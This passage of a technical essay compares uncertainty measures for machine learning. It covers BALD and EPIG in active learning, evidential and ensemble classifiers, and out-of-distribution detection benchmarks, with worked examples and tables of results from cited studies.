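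Even then, the quantity of interest may be a combination of parameters. Apgar and colleagues give the example of two molecules that bind and separate. The data may leave both rates very uncertain but determine their ratio well, which is enough to calculate how many molecules are bound once the reaction has settled. But how long a drug stays attached to its target depends only on the separation rate. A researcher who needs to know that time should count uncertainty about this rate, even if it makes no difference to any measurement taken so far. An output-space measure would also count it if the outcomes included the time to separation.

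## Choosing which data to label: learning about parameters or about predictions

A researcher who can choose the next observation has to decide whether to use it to estimate the parameters more precisely or to improve the predictions. The same choice arises in active learning, where a program selects which examples people should label. For example, a hospital may have a million scans but only a few days of a radiologist's time to label them. The program trains on the labels it has, scores the unlabeled examples (called the pool), requests a label for the highest-scoring one and trains again, until the labeling time runs out.

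### Two targets

Lindley valued an experiment by how much it was expected to reduce the entropy of the parameter. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derived a criterion for each of three things a learner might want information about. The total information gain is Lindley's measure for the parameters of a model. The mean marginal information gain averages the information about the model's predictions over a fixed set of inputs, so a researcher can restrict it to a region of interest. In statistics, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) also distinguished the two targets, comparing Lindley's measure with a predictive information defined in a similar way.

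Machine-learning researchers mostly chose the parameters. Neil Houlsby and colleagues popularised the score in 2011 under the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. For a candidate input x with an unknown label y, it is

BALD(x) = I(y;θ|x) = H(y|x) − E[ H(y|x,θ) ]

This is the mutual information. Because it is symmetric, the program can compute the score from the entropy of the predicted labels instead of the entropy of millions of weights.

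Bickford Smith and colleagues objected in 2023 that most people who use BALD want good predictions and don't care about the parameters. They proposed the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It requires a distribution over the inputs on which the model will be used. With x* for a random input from this distribution and y* for its label,

EPIG(x) = E[ I(y;y*|x,x*) ]

where the average is over x*. In words, EPIG is how much the candidate's label would reduce the entropy of the label of a random target input, on average. An earlier paper, *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), had already used the name and credited the idea to MacKay.

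### Two buttons

Suppose Ruth has a two-button machine like Young's. The right button always shows the same colour, which is equally likely to be green or red. This time the bias of the left button is unknown too, and she considers every value equally likely. Neither button gives any information about the other. She may press one button once before she has to forecast a later press.

BALD favours the right button because pressing it gives one bit of information about its hidden colour, while pressing the left button gives 0.279 bits about the left button's bias. But if she will only ever have to forecast the left button, pressing the right one gives her no useful information. Pressing the left button raises her forecast probability of seeing the same colour there next time from 1/2 to 2/3, which lowers the forecast's entropy from 1 bit to 0.918 bits.

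| Button pressed | BALD (bits) | EPIG if all later presses are on the left (bits) | EPIG if half are on each (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If a share q of later presses are on the right button, EPIG is 0.082(1−q) for the left button and q for the right. The right button scores higher once it accounts for more than about 7.6% of later presses. BALD does not depend on q, because its formula contains no distribution over future inputs.

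### Which outputs count

BALD seems to belong to both sides of the argument about measures, because it measures uncertainty at one input in output space but serves a parameter-space goal when used to choose data.

The two uses are consistent because they involve different outputs. With a single button, a press gives as much information about the bias as it does about all later presses. With several buttons, "all later presses" means unlimited presses of every button. BALD therefore measures how much information one label would give about every label the model could ever produce, while EPIG measures how much it would give about one label at an input that is likely to come up.

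*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* also examines a joint version, which measures the information about the labels of a whole set of target inputs at once. If Ruth has to forecast two later presses of the left button, pressing it once gives her 0.126 bits about the pair. For a hundred later presses, it gives her about 0.27 bits, close to the BALD score of 0.279. A press of the right button still gives her zero bits. The joint score approaches the BALD score only when the targets include everything we could learn about from the candidate.

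This also limits one of the complaints about BALD. Exact redundancy in a neural network's weights, such as rearranged hidden units, adds nothing to BALD, although Bickford Smith and colleagues mention redundant weights as a reason why parameter uncertainty and predictive uncertainty can differ. BALD's problem comes from real differences between the plausible functions at inputs that nobody will use.

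### Unlimited information about the wrong region

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that such differences can make BALD arbitrarily misleading. Their example uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The function's value has mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, and the covariance between its values at x and x′ is exp(−(x−x′)²), so values at nearby inputs are almost equal and values three units apart are nearly unrelated. Each label is the function's value plus noise with variance 1. We want predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but we collect M labels at the inputs M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M².

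For normal distributions, the information that the labels give about the function is

½ log det(K + I)

where K is the covariance matrix of the function's values at those inputs and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of K + I are all 2, and the others are at most exp(−M²). By Gershgorin's circle theorem, each eigenvalue lies no further from 2 than the sum of the other entries in some row. As M grows, that sum shrinks to zero, so the determinant approaches 2^M and the information approaches M/2 bits. Each label adds half a bit, without limit. Meanwhile, the covariance between the labels and any value we want to predict vanishes, and so does the information about that value.

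By M = 10, the labels give 5 bits about the function but less than 10^(−70) bits about its value at 1. A single label at 0.5 gives only half a bit about the function, but between 0.26 and 0.5 bits about its value at any input from 0 to 1.

Before there are any labels, BALD is half a bit at every input. After a label at 0.5, the score there falls to 0.29 bits but stays at half a bit far away, so a program that maximises BALD chooses inputs farther out. This would be sensible for some models, such as a straight line through zero with an unknown slope, where a distant label would be the best way to learn the slope and thus every prediction between 0 and 1. BALD fails in the Gaussian process because parts of the function that are far apart are unrelated.

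### Bigger and messier pools

To test the scores, Bickford Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on data chosen for labelling by BALD, by EPIG or at random, and compared their accuracy on separate test data.

| Data | Model | Label budget | Accuracy with EPIG compared with BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in a plane, 2 classes | Gaussian process | 50 | Much higher with a pool of 100,000 |
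| Telescope readings, satellite images and speech, 2 to 11 classes | Random forest, neural network | 300 | Higher or about equal |
| Handwritten digits, all equally common | Convolutional network | 300 | Higher |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 rare in the pool | Convolutional network | 300 | Higher |
| Handwritten digits, only 1 and 7 matter | Convolutional network | 300 | Much higher |

In the artificial problem, BALD gave worse accuracy as the pool grew, although every pool came from the same distribution. A larger sample contains more extreme points, and BALD tends to be highest at the extremes. With 100,000 candidates, random choice would have done far better. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite similar results from Karamcheti and others (2021), who used BALD to select questions about pictures and found that it did no better than random choice unless researchers first removed a large part of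 the pool.

In the last test with digits, four fifths of the pool was irrelevant. The classifier only had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool held 4,000 images of each of the ten digits. Any other digit received the label "neither". EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest in this test. It remained strong even when the program drew its target inputs from the pool, without information that only two digits mattered. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving little weight to rare inputs, which doesn't require a precise description of the task.

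EPIG requires more computation than BALD for classifiers. With K posterior samples and M target inputs, its computation grows with M times K, while BALD's grows with K. There is also a case for BALD when nobody knows where people will use the model, since a label that seems irrelevant now may matter later. But BALD is not neutral about future inputs either, because it gives information about an input that will never occur the same weight as information about a common one.

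### What BALD estimates

In 2025, Bickford Smith and colleagues examined why BALD often works despite these faults. They treat it as an estimate of two quantities. The first is the long-run gain in prediction, which is how much a forecast's entropy would fall after unlimited data. The second is the short-run gain in parameter knowledge, which is how much one label from the real source would reduce the entropy of the parameters on average. Its estimates of both can be wrong because BALD uses labels simulated by the model.

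They compared the errors after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations in simple models that allow exact calculation. BALD was closer to the short-run gain in parameter knowledge than to the long-run gain in prediction, and both errors shrank with more data. They do not claim that this holds in general.

For Ruth's left button, the short-run gain is 0.279 bits whatever the true bias is, as BALD predicts, but the long-run gain can be anything from zero, if the button is fair, to one bit, if it always shows the same colour.

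The same paper reports that BALD selected better training data than predictive entropy, the entropy of the current forecast. This is surprising because predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run gain in the settings studied. The paper suggests that the short-run gain matters more because active learning proceeds a few labels at a time. Another weakness of predictive entropy for choosing data is that it is highest for a button that Ruth knows to be fair, even though she can learn nothing from it.

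Even a perfect measure of the model's ignorance at each candidate would not be enough to choose which data to label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used images that several people had labelled to estimate the true probabilities. From these it calculated the true regret at each image, which is the extra loss from using the model's prediction instead of the best possible one. When the networks trained on one label per image, choosing the images with the highest regret worked worse than random choice on six of seven datasets. On another dataset, of people's apparent age, choosing by regret beat random choice, but standard scores generally did better still. The value of a label depends on how it would change the model's predictions at other inputs, and regret measures only the current error at one input.

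### Predicting how the model will learn

EPIG takes those changes into account, but only as the model predicts them. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) tested a version of EPIG on programs that classify rows of a table without further training. Such a program reads the labelled rows together with the new ones and predicts the missing labels. To score a candidate, Frey adds it to the labelled rows with each possible label in turn and measures how the predictions for the target rows change. The method needs no posterior over parameters, because EPIG depends only on joint predictions of labels.

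On 20 datasets with budgets of up to 100 labels, this version of EPIG had the best average final score, a Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance agreement) of 0.578. A rule that combines uncertainty with variety among the chosen rows scored 0.549, but it was ahead until about 60 labels. Frey attributes this to the early predictions, which contain too little information to guide the choice. A much simpler rule, labelling the nearest neighbours of the target rows about which the program was least certain, came within 0.008 of the best score with about an eighth of the computation. Frey did not test BALD, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from aiming at predictions instead of parameters.

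MacKay warned that all three of his criteria assume that the set of models under consideration contains the truth, and that this might be their main weakness. A Gaussian process raises a similar problem, since someone has to choose how quickly the covariance falls with distance. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that the usual form of EPIG for Gaussian processes ignores what a label would reveal about such settings. In the Gaussian-process example, labelling distant points that are close to each other could reveal how smooth the function is and so improve the predictions between 0 and 1, but EPIG would score those points near zero.

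### Other targets and other losses

Researchers have since adapted EPIG to other targets and tasks. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) uses it to estimate treatment effects, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses both BALD and EPIG to decide which robot tests to run next. *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) uses EPIG to decide which items to keep from a data stream, where the labels may already be known. *ALINE* (2025) extends EPIG from choosing one label to making a sequence of choices, which matters when two labels are useful only together.

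Because EPIG measures uncertainty by entropy, it also assumes logarithmic loss. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, start from any loss and choose the data expected to reduce it most. One test fitted a Gaussian process to 3 labels from an artificial curve, then used one of two scores to choose 25 more. One score targeted squared error, and the other targeted a weighted version that gave more weight to errors where the curve was high.

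| How the program chose inputs | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each score did best on its own loss, and the weighted score did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error. Both scores target predictions, so choosing predictions over parameters does not determine which data to collect. Huang and colleagues also tested a weighted EPIG on classification problems in which mistakes about two of the classes counted 50 times as much as other mistakes. With this score, the program collected more labels from those two classes and reduced the weighted loss.

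### Questions instead of labels

The unknown quantity in these scores need not be a parameter at all. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, apply the idea to large language models, programs trained to continue text. They call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it. For a request x and further context C, such as a clarification from the user, they measure it as

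H(Y|x) − E[ H(Y|x,C) ]

where Y is the model's answer and the average is over possible contexts. C can also be the wording of the instructions or a set of worked examples.

Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, and the model gives the country's figure half the time and the US state's figure the other half. The answer has an entropy of one bit. Asking which Georgia the user means would remove all of it, but more training on geography would not help. Hou and others had already used this difference in 2024 to detect ambiguous questions. They called the uncertainty aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to call uncertainty irreducible and then reduce it by asking the user.

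However, the formula equals the mutual information only if the model's answer without the clarification matches the average of its answers with each possible clarification. If a model assumes the user means the country unless told otherwise, its answers have no entropy before or after the clarification, so the formula gives zero even though the question is ambiguous. Averaging the two clarified answers first would give the correct value of one bit.

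Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also state that the amounts from independent sources of uncertainty add up, which is not true in general. Two facts can each be uninformative about the answer alone but determine it together, as the hidden switch and the matching sensor did for the next light. A program that scored possible questions one at a time would then select neither. Another practical limit, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to list the possible sources of uncertainty in advance and find a way to vary each one.

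## Image classifiers: counts of evidence, disagreement, and what benchmarks can settle

Researchers often defend a measure of uncertainty by showing that it works well on trained image classifiers. Two kinds of classifier supply the second-order distributions that these measures need. An evidential network processes an image once and outputs a distribution over predicted probabilities. A deep ensemble instead supplies a separate prediction from each of its networks.

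### Counts of evidence

An evidential classifier usually outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter for each class. Each press of Ruth's button adds one to the sum of her parameters, so researchers call this sum a count of evidence, or pseudo-count. They take a low count to mean that epistemic uncertainty about the image is high.

They do not agree that the count is the number to report. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, list sixteen methods. Six report the count, five a variance, four the mutual information and one the entropy of the second-order distribution. These numbers can rank the same beliefs differently:

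| Belief | Count | Differential entropy (nats) | Mutual information (bits) | Expected pairwise divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.5 |
| Beta(1.9, 0.1) | 2 | −7.49 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 4 | −0.125 | 0.158 | 0.25 |

The first two beliefs have the same count, but the first has twice the mutual information of the second. Beta(1.9, 0.1) is more uncertain than Beta(2, 2) by the count but less uncertain by mutual information.

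For a fixed number of classes, ranking images by their counts is equivalent to ranking them by expected pairwise divergence, which is an output-space measure. The count looks like a parameter-space measure because it describes how concentrated a belief is, but it determines the expected pairwise divergence, which is exactly 1/(a+b) for a beta distribution and K−1 divided by the count for a Dirichlet distribution over K classes.

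The belief with the lowest count depends on how the network is built. If the parameters can be any positive numbers, a count near zero means almost all the probability lies at the extremes, as Omar's does. Jürgens and colleagues mention that some networks keep every parameter at one or above, and in those the uniform distribution has the lowest count.

Jürgens and colleagues also show that training generally does not make the count follow the amount of data, despite the name "evidence." One common training loss scores only the averaged prediction. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5, 5) both give an even chance, so they have the same loss whatever the label is, and training does not favor either count. Another loss scores each plausible prediction separately and averages the scores. By Jensen's inequality, spreading out the belief can only raise that average, so a flexible network minimizes this loss by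 putting all its probability on one prediction, as if it had unlimited evidence.

Most methods therefore add a penalty for confident beliefs, but the strength of the penalty largely determines how much uncertainty the network outputs. In a simulation, Jürgens and colleagues trained an ordinary network 100 times, each time on a fresh sample of data, to see how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' spread differed substantially from this variation at every penalty strength tested.

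### Ten networks and very little data

Wimmer and colleagues tested the entropy split on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained ensembles of ten networks on 1% to 100% of the images. They also used a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws ten sets of weights from a Gaussian around the trained weights. The table gives the average mutual information on test images, as a share of its maximum.

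| Images and method | 1% of the data | 2% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ensemble | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.152 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR10, Laplace | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, ensemble | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, Laplace | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.072 |

Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to start near its maximum and fall as the amount of training data grew. In three of the four cases, it was low even with 1% of the data. On CIFAR10 with 1% of the data, the ensemble's measured uncertainty was mostly aleatoric (0.71, against 0.23 epistemic), although aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on how many images a network has seen.

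The measure itself explains much of the CIFAR10 result. Suppose a learner considers every list of probabilities for ten classes equally likely. The averaged prediction has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, and the average entropy of the plausible predictions is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 1.929 nats

The mutual information is the difference, 0.374 nats, which is 16% of the maximum. The ensemble's 23% is therefore higher than a uniform posterior would give. The experiment cannot settle whether 16% is too low for a uniform posterior, which is the old dispute about ignorance and conflict.

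The MNIST results need another explanation. With the same images and the same formula, the Laplace approximation gave a value 44 times the ensemble's. The way a program produces its plausible models can evidently matter more than the measure it applies to them. The number of models also matters. With five models instead of ten, the Laplace value fell from 0.77 to 0.58, partly because the disagreement among five models cannot exceed log 5, or 0.70 on this scale.

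In another test, Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images to three by three pixels. The MNIST ensemble's total uncertainty rose to 0.54, but the epistemic part, which they had expected to rise, was only 0.012. But this low value may be correct, because the networks had the full training set and additional blurred digits would not restore the lost detail.

### Ensembles whose members agree too much

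Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, attributed the same failing to the approximation of the posterior. They proposed that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise as the network gets larger, since a larger network can represent more functions. They tested ensembles of ten networks, varying the size of the networks, on MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

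Mutual information fell at every increase in training data on MNIST, but at only 42% of the increases on CIFAR10. Larger networks had higher mutual information in at most 17% of comparisons on any dataset. Evidential networks did no better in the comparisons of network size.

Fellaji and colleagues point out that, with an exact posterior, independent examples lower mutual information on average. They conclude that only a poor approximation could have caused the increases, which is too strong, because the theorem averages over the data that the learner expects. Someone who holds Beta(9.9, 0.1) expects green 99% of the time, and a single red light raises their mutual information from 0.027 to 0.056 bits. If red is actually common, exact updating can raise mutual information too. A poor approximation is still the more likely cause on MNIST, given how far apart the two methods of Wimmer and colleagues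 were.

To make the networks disagree more, Fellaji and colleagues propose a "conflictual loss". Each of the ten networks is assigned its own class and trains as if every twenty real examples came with one extra example of that class.

| | Ordinary ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Average mutual information, MNIST | 0.014 | 0.245 |
| Average mutual information, CIFAR10 | 0.102 | 0.507 |
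| Average accuracy, MNIST | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Average accuracy, CIFAR10 | 61.6% | 61.8% |

Mutual information now changed in the expected direction in at least 96% of comparisons, for both data and network size, and accuracy did not fall.

But the method changes the belief, not the measure. Networks that have learned little else will each lean towards a different class, so the ensemble's initial belief is more like Omar's than Ruth's. The method meets the demand for high initial uncertainty by starting with the kind of belief that mutual information already ranks highest.

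The extra examples also cause a problem when data are plentiful. Their number grows in proportion to the real ones, so the data never outweigh them as they would a prior. Even with unlimited data, if an image's label is certain, nine of the ten networks would minimise their own loss by giving their favoured class a probability of 1/21. The mutual information would stay at about 0.14 bits even though there was nothing left to learn.

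### What the disagreement consists of

The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same data and differ only because of random choices during training. To find out how much disagreement this leaves out, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, made many versions of each training set by giving the examples random weights, and trained several networks on each version. This let them split the disagreement into a part from the training set and a part from randomness in training.

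| Data | Training-set part ÷ randomness part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ randomness part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Randomness in training accounted for most of the disagreement, and ordinary ensembles captured most of that. The two ranked test cases similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part of epistemic uncertainty.

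The experiments support this as a description of what ensembles measure, but less well as a reason to think that the amount they measure is right. Jain and Bates prove that disagreement among models fitted to reweighted data approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. The proof assumes that the data identify the parameters and that training finds the best-fitting ones. Under those assumptions, random starting weights would make no difference to the result, so the theorem does not cover the disagreement they cause, which was the largest part in the experiments. Jain and Bates acknowledge that identifiable parameters are a doubtful assumption for neural networks.

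### Spotting unfamiliar images

A common benchmark mixes familiar test images with images of a kind absent from the classifier's training data, and tests whether the unfamiliar ones receive higher uncertainty. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

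Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) used this benchmark to compare mutual information with the expected pairwise divergence. The classifiers had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside those classes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Dropout switches off random units at each prediction, so a single network gives many different outputs for the same image.

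| Test images | Source of the plausible models | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Monte Carlo sampling of weights | 0.675 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet-O | Dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet-O | Ensemble of last layers only | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| ImageNet-O | Ensemble of different networks | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| ImageNet-A | Monte Carlo sampling of weights | 0.785 | 0.792 |
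| ImageNet-A | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-A | Ensemble of last layers only | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-A | Ensemble of different networks | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Pairwise divergence did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the other measure did better for the most accurate detector, the ensemble of different networks on ImageNet-A. Both are output-space measures, so the results don't support either side of the dispute about Ruth and Omar.

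The advantage of epistemic measures in general is also uncertain. In their later paper, Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on four sets of images and tested them on sixteen pairings of familiar and unfamiliar sets. Total or aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar images best in fifteen of the pairings. They suggest this may be because the familiar images contain little noise. If nearly every familiar image has an obvious label, any uncertainty is a sign of an unfamiliar one, whatever its source. When they instead blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar photographs, the epistemic measures worked better at moderate levels of corruption.

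### Three tasks, three measures

Hofman and colleagues argue that no single measure is best for every use. They calculate total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with three losses and test the resulting measures on three tasks. The epistemic part is the familiar mutual information for logarithmic loss and the familiar variance for squared error. The third, zero-one loss, counts wrong predictions.

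In selective prediction, a program may withhold its most doubtful predictions and is scored by its average loss on the rest. Hofman and colleagues prove that it should withhold the predictions with the highest expected loss, which is the total uncertainty calculated with the task's loss. They tested this with a forest of 20 decision trees that predicted the type of tree cover on a piece of land. The table shows the error rate averaged over all levels of withholding.

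| Uncertainty used to withhold predictions | Logarithmic | Squared error | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Aleatoric | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Epistemic | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.233 |

The matching measure, zero-one total uncertainty, was best. The evidence for exact matching is weaker with other task losses. When the task used squared error, the zero-one measure did slightly better than the matching one, 0.356 against 0.358, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The dispute over Ruth and Omar doesn't matter in this task, because both expect to guess the next light wrongly half the time, so a program should be equally willing to withhold either guess.

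Mutual information was the best of the three epistemic measures at detecting unfamiliar images on every dataset. With an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR10 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.872 for mutual information, 0.868 for the variance and 0.776 for zero-one loss. As in Lena's case, the zero-one measure is zero when all the networks make the same guess.

The gap was much larger for a dropout network trained on ImageNet, where mutual information scored 0.969 on house numbers and the variance 0.580. This is probably because the network spread its probability over many of the 1,000 classes, which lowers the variance, as happens with rare outcomes. Hofman and colleagues compared only epistemic measures on this task, so their result is compatible with the finding that total uncertainty often detects unfamiliar images better.

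For the third task, active learning, Hofman and colleagues used six image datasets, starting with 100 to 1,000 labels and adding the same number in each of 50 rounds. Errors fell with the fewest labels when they chose images by the zero-one measure. They argue that a label helps most where plausible models disagree about which class is most likely, because only a change in the most likely class can correct an error. This fits a task scored by errors, although the measure ignores a label's effect on other images.

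Later experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues show that such rankings can change with the task and dataset. Pairwise divergence, which had done well at detection on ImageNet, was among the worst measures for choosing which MNIST images to label. Mutual information did about as well as total uncertainty on that task. On a dataset of clothing images, all the epistemic measures did worse than total uncertainty and no better than random choice.

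### Useful scores and correct amounts

AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty values, so halving every value would leave it unchanged. On MNIST, conflictual ensembles had more than seventeen times the average mutual information of ordinary ensembles, but they were slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with an average AUROC of 0.862 against 0.883. The benchmark cannot show which of the two amounts of mutual information was closer to the networks' actual epistemic uncertainty.

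The order of the values can be misleading too, because a classifier may lack the evidence to label a familiar kind of image, yet have enough to label an image from a new collection with confidence. Hofman and colleagues warn that detection scores depend on which unfamiliar images researchers choose, and that nobody can observe the true uncertainty directly.

The simulation by Jürgens and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a reported amount of epistemic uncertainty is correct, because it compares that amount with how much predictions vary across fresh training sets. But this comparison makes that variation the standard by definition, and they say it need not be the true epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian with only one training set could reasonably choose another standard.

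A direct comparison of parameter spread and predictive disagreement would score each image's second-order distribution by both its entropy and its mutual information. If entropy identified more of the unfamiliar images, that would be a good reason to use it in detectors, but not to call it the true measure of epistemic uncertainty.
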